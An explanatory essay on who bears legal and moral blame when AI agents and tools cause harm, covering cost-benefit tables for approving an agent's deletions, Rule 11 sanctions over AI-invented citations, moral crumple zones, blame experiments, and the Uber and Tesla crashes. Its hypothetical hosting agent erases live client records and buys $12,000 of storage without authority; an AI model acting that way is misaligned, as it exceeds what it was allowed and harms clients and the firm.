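Careful review can be the better precaution under different assumptions. With the original workload, careful review alone would be cheaper only if restriction cost more than about $241,000 a year, eight times the assumed price. Restriction could cost that much if clients paid for immediate, permanent erasure and any restriction held up most of the firm's work.

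A smaller workload makes a much bigger difference. If the agent asks for approval only 1,000 times a year, reviewing each proposal for three minutes takes 50 hours and costs $4,000. In the table, the catch rates and hourly cost stay the same, and one or two of the other assumptions change at a time.

| Assumptions | Quick review | Careful review | Restriction with quick review | Restriction with careful review |
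|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $291,000 | $280,000 | **$69,000** | $238,000 |
| Restriction costs $250,000 | $291,000 | **$280,000** | $289,000 | $458,000 |
| 1,000 proposals, ten dangerous | $280,000 | $84,000 | $58,000 | **$42,000** |
| 1,000 proposals, two dangerous | $56,000 | **$20,000** | $36,000 | $36,000 |

If ten of the 1,000 proposals are dangerous, the firm should restrict deletion and the engineer should also review carefully. If only two are dangerous, the restriction is no longer worth $30,000 and careful review is the cheapest precaution. An engineer could fairly be expected to review carefully if they had an hour a week for 20 proposals and a screen that showed what each would do.

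Faster review would help too. Once the firm has restricted deletion, a review that catches eight in ten dangerous proposals is worth doing for all 50,000 proposals if each review takes less than 28 seconds. In the original case, the engineer's three-minute review is hard to justify mainly because so many harmless proposals have to be reviewed as well.

### What courts and companies can know

Real courts don't have these tables. Calabresi and Hirschoff quote Hand's own warning, in an earlier case, that the quantities in his test can hardly be estimated in practice. According to Cirace, the standard economic model assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and that courts never make mistakes. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a 1980 article by Rizzo, who argued that accident law cannot achieve efficiency and should therefore stop pursuing it.

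AI may make the problem worse. Htin points out that if a hospital uses a tool because it detects patterns no doctor can see, the burden of checking its output by eye is close to infinite. When courts can't define the burden, they may rely on hindsight and infer from the accident that somebody was careless. The engineer would be easy to blame, since the deletion looks obviously wrong once the client has complained.

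But uncertainty about costs weakens the case against the engineer much more than the case against the firm. If time cost $85 an hour instead of $80, or careful review took three and a quarter minutes instead of three, the extra review would cost more than it saved and the engineer would pass the Hand test. The firm would still fail it even if the restriction cost seven times as much. A court that knew the costs only roughly could therefore still be fairly confident that the firm had the better precaution.

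The firm's best defence is that it may not have known how many dangerous deletions the agent would propose. With quick review in place, the restriction pays for itself only if the firm can expect more than about 1.2 of them a year, and a firm with a new agent and no accidents may not know whether to expect one or ten. Htin suggests that incident databases could supply such estimates, and that insurers could too, because they collect accident data and a firm will adopt a precaution that costs less than the premium it saves.

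Companies may also not know which of them can take the cheapest precaution. The provider may assume that the deployer keeps backups, while the deployer assumes that dangerous commands will trigger a clear warning. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when neither party knows the other's costs, each may rely on the other, because care by either reduces the expected liability of both. They call the result a "tragedy of common safety". They prefer fining parties that fail to take a precaution, whether or not an accident follows, but admit that their model assumes an ideal regulator. A regulator that fined firms for giving agents unrestricted power to delete would need to know that restrictions are usually cheap, but not who caused each loss.

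### Fairness and the remaining losses

The party that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost is not always the one that should pay for it. Suppose the firm has 100 clients, and each could keep a copy of its own data for $100 a year. Together the clients could prevent the same nine losses for $10,000, while the firm would have to spend $30,000. A test based only on cost would leave the losses with the clients, even though the firm created the danger and the clients had trusted it with their data.

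Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, describes an alternative that considers how much risk the parties impose on each other and whether anyone has an excuse. The hosting firm's agent endangers the clients' data, while the clients impose no comparable risk on the firm. On this view, the firm should probably pay even for the $28,000 of losses expected each year after it restricts deletion. The Hand test would leave those losses on the clients, because nobody failed to take a worthwhile precaution.

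Fairness can decide who bears the $28,000 without making prevention more expensive, at least in theory. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe a reverse Hand test, under which the injurer pays unless only the victim could have prevented the accident for less than it cost. If everyone had perfect information, this test would prevent the same accidents as the ordinary one, but injurers rather than victims would pay for accidents that are not worth preventing.

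It can also be fair to blame an engineer who knowingly approves the erasure of live records. The firm could still prevent the year's losses as a whole at the lowest cost, but its failure to spend $30,000 does not excuse the engineer's choice.

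## When the law still relies on the last person to decide

Most courts no longer sort accident claims by the order of events, but some areas of law still give special weight to the person who decides last. A lawyer who signs a court filing must answer for its contents, whoever wrote it. A drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. If these rules make sense, perhaps the hosting engineer's approval should also count for a lot.

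### The case for a personal signature

Crootof and colleagues describe a fear that people will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility for bad outcomes. A required signature makes this harder because it attaches a person's name to the decision before anyone knows the outcome. The argument for requiring a signature has five premises.

| Premise | Does it depend on the signer's control? |
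|---|---|
| People harmed by a decision should be able to get an explanation from an identifiable person | No |
| A signature identifies that person in advance | No |
| People who expect to answer for a decision check it more carefully | Yes, because they need time and information to check it |
| Careful checking finds enough errors to be worthwhile | Yes |
| The signer can refuse, and a refusal prevents the harm | Yes |

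The two premises about explanation support a duty to explain even for an approver with very little control. But the explanation may not be worth much, because, as Crootof and colleagues point out, it is little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation unless the human understands the algorithm's grounds. The hosting engineer might only be able to say that the prompt described a routine clean-up, but that would at least point the client to whoever wrote the prompt.

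Blame and liability also depend on the other three premises, and the incentive to check is weak when danger is rare. Suppose the hosting firm docks the engineer $500 for every dangerous deletion that gets through. With one dangerous proposal in 5,000 and the catch rates used earlier, reviewing each proposal for three minutes instead of glancing at it for ten seconds would save the engineer an average of five cents per proposal, or about a dollar for each hour of reviewing. By contrast, a lawyer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an AI-written brief contains an invented case, and expects a $5,000 fine if it does, saves an expected $1,000 by spending an afternoon checking.

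The most practical part of the argument is probably that a checkpoint gives someone a chance to refuse, even if the approver often misses it. Nobody has that chance when an agent never stops.

### Superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability for harm they helped cause. American courts usually ask whether the later event was among the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. Suppose the engineer, who has a grudge against a client, notices that the agent has mistakenly proposed erasing the client's records and approves the deletion to ruin the client. The provider could argue that it had no reason to expect sabotage, and might well escape liability.

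The defence fails if the later act was foreseeable in general terms, however odd the details. In a 1980 New York case, a contractor had put only a flimsy barrier around a hole it was digging in a street. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into the site and injured a worker. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor because a car entering the site was the kind of accident a proper barrier should have prevented. A hosting firm that leaves deletion unrestricted is in a similar position, since backups are meant to protect against an approver's mistake.

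Even a successful defence only removes the earlier party from the case, and the engineer's liability still depends on whether the engineer did anything wrong. Comparative fault has also made the doctrine less necessary. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Connecticut abandoned it for cases where the later act was merely negligent, because a jury could divide the fault among the parties. The court kept the doctrine for unforeseeable intentional harms, crimes and forces of nature.

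### The learned intermediary rule

The maker of a dangerous product normally has to warn the people who will use it. For prescription drugs, most American states let the maker warn the prescribing doctor instead. The doctor, known as a "learned intermediary", knows the patient's history, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits and decides whether to prescribe it. If the maker gave an adequate warning and the doctor carelessly ignored it, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but cannot sue the maker for failing to warn.

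The rule does not protect a maker whose warning was inadequate, for instance because it buried a serious risk among trivial ones. A maker can also lose protection if it has reason to know that no doctor will make an individual judgement. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a baby who developed polio after a nurse at a county clinic gave her an oral vaccine. The manufacturer could foresee that clinics would vaccinate people without a doctor assessing each one, so it could not rely on a doctor to consider the warning. More generally, under the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, a maker should warn patients directly if it has reason to know that their doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

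AI providers could clearly benefit from a similar argument. In Chief Healthcare Executive's *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?*, published soon after the Uber crash, law professor Michael Froomkin predicts that when a system advises a human, "the person is going to take the fall". The article adds that designers can say their system was only advisory and they were not the last in the chain.

Courts developed the rule for drugs and medical devices, so the hosting firm's provider would have to persuade a judge to extend it. The comparison with medicine might not help the provider anyway. A prompt that describes a destructive command as a routine clean-up is like a misleading drug label, and an engineer who approves 200 proposals a day is more like the nurse at the vaccination clinic than a doctor who knows the patient.

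### Ratification

Ratification makes a person or company (the principal) responsible for something that someone else did on its behalf without authority. Suppose the maintenance agent signs the hosting firm up for $12,000 of extra storage without authority. The finance director reads the contract, sees the price and keeps using the storage. If a human employee had made the purchase, the firm would have ratified it and would have to pay.

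Ratification generally fails if the principal did not know the important facts. The firm would not normally ratify a ten-year commitment by paying an invoice that concealed it. But a director who knows that details are missing and decides not to ask may bind the firm.

This doctrine gives little support for blaming an approver. It binds the firm as principal, and the engineer only acts on the firm's behalf. It also concerns acts that have already happened, whereas approval at a checkpoint comes beforehand and is ordinary authorisation. Its knowledge requirement is still a useful analogy. An engineer misled by the words "routine clean-up" has not accepted the loss of live records, unless the engineer knew such descriptions were unreliable and chose not to look further.

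### Lawyers and invented citations

In hundreds of cases, lawyers have had to answer for filing briefs with citations invented by AI. Language models sometimes make up court decisions with plausible names, dates and quotations. In American federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, among other things, existing law supports the legal arguments or there is a reasonable case for changing the law. The lawyer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

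The duty is therefore to investigate, so a signer can meet it and still be wrong. A lawyer who reads every cited case in a reputable database has probably complied even if the database contains an error. But the lawyer cannot leave the investigation to a colleague. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court described a signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable".

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's claim against an airline. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts that the passenger's brief cited seven cases that did not exist. A lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague had signed the brief without reading any of the cases. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers produced purported copies of the opinions. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty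 on both lawyers and their firm.

By 18 February 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 239 cases of American lawyers submitting hallucinated material, according to Elrod. One of the most useful for seeing how responsibility is divided is *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Five lawyers had signed two briefs in a patent dispute. One brief cited a Kansas decision that did not exist, attributed invented quotations to real cases, and relied on other real cases that did not support its argument. The second brief repeated some of the errors.

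| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter, from another firm | Used ChatGPT for research, checked none of the results and told no colleague | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer, who managed his firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Read neither brief and was abroad when they were filed | $3,000 |
| Local counsel | Read both on the day they were due, checked no citations and filed them | $1,000 |
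| Junior associate | Drafted sound parts of one brief and made minor edits to the other | None |

The judge held that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11, because each had signed and none had checked the citations. She applied an objective standard, under which good faith was no defence. Some appeals courts, however, require bad faith when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side. She based the penalties on each lawyer's relative fault and on what would deter a repetition. The drafter also lost permission to appear in that court and had to report himself to his licensing authorities.

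Local counsel was the last of the five to act, but his fine was a fifth of the drafter's and a third of that for each lawyer who had read nothing. This was partly because he had apologised and his firm had adopted a new checking policy. Even so, a rule that blamed whoever acted last would have given him the largest penalty. In *Lexos*, the court used the signatures to establish who had broken the rule and each lawyer's conduct to set the penalty.

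Other judges have drawn similar distinctions. Mondaq's *Signature Sanctions* describes a Wyoming case in which the lead lawyer paid $3,000 and two signers who had taken no part in the work paid $1,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

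### Why the signer usually had control

The drafter in *Lexos* could easily have prevented the errors. He first used ChatGPT on 28 June, nine days before the brief was due. The judge listed 11 faulty items in the main brief. If each had taken 15 minutes to check, he could have found them all in two hours and 45 minutes. He was caring for two dying relatives at the time. The judge was sympathetic but pointed out that he could have asked the court for more time or a colleague for help.

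He also had some warning. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes an observation that AI systems are more likely to invent citations when little real authority supports what the user wants. So a lawyer who receives perfect support for a difficult argument has a particular reason to check that it is real.

Looking up a case by name does not catch every error. Elrod notes that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. A signer who finds the case in a database still has to read the relevant pages, which takes longer but is ordinary legal work.

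The signer can also explain what happened, and honesty affects the penalty. The lawyer in Elrod's case blamed inaccurate summaries on public legal websites. The judges checked the available summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the false quotations in them. They fined her $2,500 and thought she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

Personal responsibility has not solved the problem, even among people with this much control. In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each, and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, over more than two dozen false citations and misrepresentations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026) quotes the court as saying that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". LawNext's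 *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations. The court did not need to, because lawyers must verify everything they file, whatever its source.

Rule 11 may still do a lot of good, since a count of failures omits the lawyers who checked a brief because they feared a fine. But the cases are a reason not to assume that a signature produces careful review, especially from people who have less control than a lawyer.

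### The lawyer, the doctor and the engineer

The three signers differ on several of the conditions of control.

| | Lawyer signing a brief | Doctor prescribing a drug | Hosting engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can read every cited case | Knows the patient, but relies on the maker for much of what is known about the drug | Sees a prompt that may not show whether a database is live |
| Time | Usually days, though local counsel may get only hours | Often minutes, with a chance to follow up | Ten seconds |
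| Expertise | Trained to find and interpret cases | Trained to weigh a drug's risks for a patient | Probably enough, if the screen shows what matters |
| Power to refuse | Can withhold a signature or ask for more time | Can prescribe something else or nothing | Can reject a proposal, but has to keep up with 200 a day |

The lawyer has the strongest position because they can check the AI's work against evidence that exists independently of the AI. A doctor cannot rerun a drug trial before writing a prescription. The learned intermediary rule allows for this by requiring the drug's maker to give an adequate warning and the doctor to use it sensibly for a particular patient. Dividing responsibility similarly in the hosting case would make the provider and the firm responsible for what the prompt shows, and the engineer responsible for how carefully they use it.

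A lawyer is also more able to refuse than an engineer. The judge in *Lexos* told the lawyers who had read nothing that they "did not have to sign". A lawyer with 200 briefs to sign in a day would have a professional duty to refuse most of them. An engineer who refused 200 proposals for lack of time to read them would stop the firm's maintenance work, and would probably have no professional body to cite in defence.

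### Supervisors and firms

A lawyer's choices also depend partly on the firm. Partners decide who checks what, and firms set workloads and rules about AI. The junior associate in *Lexos* had not been told to review the law in the main brief, which a lawyer with 30 years' experience had written. The judge called the associate's position "untenable" and spared him a fine, but still admonished him publicly. That seems harsh, because although he had the skill to look up the citations, he had little freedom to challenge a senior colleague's work, and his supervisors had taken no part in reviewing the briefs.

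In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989), the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed a court to punish the lawyer who signed a filing, but not the lawyer's firm. A 1993 amendment reversed that result. Under Rule 11, a firm is now jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Outcomes for firms vary. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer and a firm to pay more than $47,000 in legal fees and publicly reprimanded both. Midpage's *Johnson v. Dunn* summarises an Alabama case in which the judge examined each lawyer's role, punished three, and cleared two others and the firm, where investigations had found no widespread use of invented citations. The judge relied on the court's inherent authority because Rule 11 did not directly apply to the motions in question.

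The judge in *Lexos* did not fine any firm, but she ordered the lead lawyer to introduce citation-checking procedures at his firm. The firm already prohibited using AI to draft court documents. She thought a ban without training, enforcement or verification would not prevent another incident, particularly when the firm worked with outside lawyers whom the ban did not cover.

Her order corrects the process that led three of the firm's lawyers to sign without checking, which fining the associate would not have done. The order does not excuse the drafter, who had nine days to check the tool's results. Unlike the hosting engineer, he had largely set his own working conditions, because he had set up his own small practice and chosen the tool.

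## How people and courts blame the human nearest the harm

The judges who fined lawyers for invented citations mostly looked at what each lawyer had done. When an automated system fails, the public often blames the operator before anyone has examined the other people involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology by absorbing blame for a system they had limited control over.

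### Three Mile Island

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened, as designed, but the valve then stuck open and the water around the core drained away. A backup supply couldn't help because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

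The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water in the system. So they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about the regulator's report began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only near the end. A presidential commission recommended designing controls with people in mind, but also said the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

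The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. She complains that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. We therefore need to judge separately how much control someone had before calling them a moral crumple zone. The operators had little, because their instruments misled them. Her other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, is less clear. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover from the stall, though years of relying on the autopilot had left two of them badly prepared to do it.

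Elish chose her accidents to illustrate the idea and relied largely on news coverage, so they don't show how common crumple zones are. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation, when the manufacturer was already known to be at fault.

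### Crumple zones and responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap, in 2004. A system that learns may do harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, so nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. A moral crumple zone, by contrast, is a person who takes blame that mostly belongs to others.

The hosting firm could have foreseen that its agent would sometimes propose a destructive command, and could have restricted deletion for $30,000 a year, so the data loss is not a responsibility gap. It is closer to "responsibility abundance", in which so many people might be responsible that it is hard to settle on one. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use the term in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, citing the philosopher Maximilian Kiener.

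A gap in responsibility would require much more unusual facts. Suppose the provider had tested the agent thoroughly, the firm had restricted deletion and kept backups, and the agent still corrupted both the data and the backups in a way no expert had thought possible. Nobody would then be at fault for the client's lost data. A legislature could make somebody pay anyway, but it would be unfair to say that the engineer should have noticed.

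Elish thinks operators tend to absorb the blame when a gap in accountability opens. A firm can also claim a gap that doesn't exist. If it persuades people that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, it escapes blame without having to blame an engineer.

### Sharing control with a machine

To test whether people tend to blame the operator, researchers can keep an accident the same and change who was involved. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake, and either could be a human or a machine.

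In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points on a 100-point scale.

In the other crashes, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both had made a mistake. These crashes more closely resemble a bad approval, where the agent is the main driver and the approver is the second. The table shows how many extra points of blame a driver received for being human and for being the second to act. In the first three studies, the blame score also includes ratings of who caused the death.

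| Study | Participants | Extra for being human | Extra for being last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2. Short descriptions, compared with single-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one pedestrian and five | 389 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5. Newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

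Humans received more blame than machines in every study, but drivers who acted last received little or no more blame than those who acted first. The gap between humans and machines varied a lot and was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. It was much wider in the first two studies than in the fifth.

The effect seems to come mainly from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 68 points when another machine was supposed to step in and 57 when a human was, though it had done the same thing both times. If people are equally lenient towards a provider's agent, a human approver protects the provider's reputation a little even when the approver catches no mistakes.

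Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar pattern in office work. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, and learned that the pair had made a harmful mistake. Nothing in the story showed which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a slider with the employee at one end and the teammate at the other. In two of the studies, all participants imagined being the employee, and in another, only some did.

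| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Increase when the teammate was an AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | One's own | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 | Someone else's | 0.71 for a serious harm, 0.60 for a minor one |
| 3 | 296 | One's own | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 | Both versions | 0.40 for someone else's, 0.46 for one's own |

These effects are mostly medium-sized. In the third study, people gave themselves 58.9 out of 100 points of blame when they worked with an AI and 48.5 when they worked with a colleague. This is surprising because we usually expect people to blame others.

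Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less autonomous than a person, and therefore as less responsible. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points. More than half of the effect remains unexplained, and the analysis can't prove that beliefs about autonomy caused the judgements about responsibility.

The slider also had only two ends. Participants who thought that the bank had trained its staff badly, or that the vendor had sold it a faulty system, could not say so. Those who thought it makes no sense to hold software responsible had to move the slider towards the employee. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that this matters, because adding a developer to the story in that study lowered participants' ratings of the human user and left their ratings of the AI largely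 unchanged. So people may be putting some responsibility on the nearest human that they would assign to another human if the story mentioned one.

### Radiologists, doctors and the machine's advice

Mock-jury studies of radiologists test whether an AI's opinion changes how people judge the same human mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sued. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version with no AI, one in which the AI also missed the bleeding, or one in which the AI found it. They also told some participants how often the AI made mistakes.

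Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong, a third sided with the patient.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked. In every version, the AI gave the same correct warning, the radiologist rejected it, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. Participants may have taken the extra reading as evidence of care, which is reasonable for a juror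 to consider.

Following an AI system's advice also seems to offer some protection. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The case concerned the dose of a cancer drug.

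When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision at an average of 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting it and 5.03 for rejecting it, a difference too small to matter. The German doctors also preferred colleagues who accepted standard advice. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so this preference matters beyond lay jurors.

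None of these studies asked people to divide blame between the doctor and the maker of the AI, but they suggest how people might judge an approver. The hosting engineer agreed with the agent, so if colleagues judge approvals as these participants judged doctors, the engineer might get a little sympathy for following the machine. If the firm also had an automated checker and the engineer approved a deletion it flagged, the engineer would be like the radiologist who overruled a correct warning. An approver who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow whatever the software recommends, which makes sign-off a poor way to get independent human judgement.

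### How overseers see their own part

Approvers don't always feel as responsible as other people think they are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

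Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Faas and colleagues don't report a standard effect size, but their test statistic implies that the number of options explained about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers. Participants with two options and those with six did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly with the number of options, and ratings of the AI's changed only slightly.

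Choosing between one proposed action and nothing is very close to answering an ordinary approval prompt. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, and they seem not to have seen refusal as a real option because it would not have saved the drone. A hosting engineer can usually prevent a loss by refusing, so the engineer may feel more responsible than the participants did. But where a refusal would leave an urgent problem unsolved, an organisation could blame someone who thinks, with some justification, that the machine made the decision.

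Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, and a person can feel blameless and still be at fault. Their participants had nothing at stake and no expertise with drones. The single-option group made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies because the AI always left them the correct action. A design that weakens the sense of responsibility may therefore still prevent more crashes.

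### When people blame the machine or the company

People do sometimes blame the machine. Awad and Levine's participants blamed the car when it initiated a swerve into a pedestrian. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's experiment in which automated drivers received more blame than human drivers in every situation tested.

Blaming software is a practical problem because software can't pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that offered the AI system and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four cases. Of the 190 who passed a check on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. In a case where an AI deleted a business's data, one participant put 65% of the fault on the AI because it had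 acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants who had first divided the fault the same way now divided it differently from one another. The table shows how the change would affect what each party owed on a hypothetical loss of $40,000 if each paid only its own share.

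| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three participants | 10% ($4,000) | 40% ($16,000) | 35% ($14,000) | 15% ($6,000) |
| Participant who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% ($4,000) | 55% ($22,000) | 35% ($14,000) | |
| Participant who kept the others in proportion | 12% ($4,800) | 47% ($18,800) | 41% ($16,400) | |
| Participant who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% ($10,000) | 30% ($12,000) | 45% ($18,000) | |

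The last participant's company would pay less than it did when the participant assigned some of the blame to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues call such shifts "blame leakage". If the company should absorb all the blame first assigned to the AI, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If the AI's share should instead be divided in proportion to everyone else's existing shares, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The second measure is better evidence of a pull towards blaming individuals, because a participant who keeps those proportions shows no new preference about whom to blame. By that measure, most answers showed no such pull.

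People and courts sometimes place substantial blame on makers and employers too. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people held both the developers and the users of a machine responsible for harm, but expected the developers to pay more. Studies found that real American jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, although they were also suspicious of injured people. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that did not involve AI, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. We might hope a jury would divide fault between the hosting engineer and the firm in roughly the same way.

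### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Elish recounts that within days the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

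The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final report in November 2019. The report described failures by the driver, the software and the company, but only the driver faced a criminal charge.

| | What the NTSB found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Was looking at a personal phone and not watching the road, which the NTSB called the probable cause | Negligent homicide charge in 2020, guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, three years' supervised probation |
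| Software | Never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, failed to predict her path and held off braking for a second after recognising the emergency | Uber suspended testing and changed the system |
| Uber | Assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about their tendency to stop paying attention | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in March 2019, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family |

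The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, treats the driver as a moral crumple zone because she was charged even though the automated system had also failed to identify Herzberg. But the software's failure does not by itself show that the charge was unfair. By the conditions set out earlier, the driver had much more control than the hosting engineer, because she could see the road, knew how to drive and could brake without anyone's permission.

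Uber had also made its driver's lapse more likely and more dangerous. A few months before the crash, it reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. It had video of its drivers at work but rarely checked it. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, and Elish notes that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber made all these decisions before the last few seconds, and only Uber could have changed them.

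The description fits Tempe only in part. The driver, the only party held criminally responsible, deserved some blame but probably not all of it. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB's final report on the company's safety failings. Criminal law also has no way to assign 60% of the fault to one party and 40% to another. Prosecutors could have charged both the driver and Uber, but each charge would have needed its own proof. A video of the driver looking down was probably easier to present to a jury than decisions made by many people over many months.

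### Benavides v. Tesla

The civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could divide the fault. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

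McGee settled with the victims before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to nearly $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left an appeal as Tesla's main way to challenge it.

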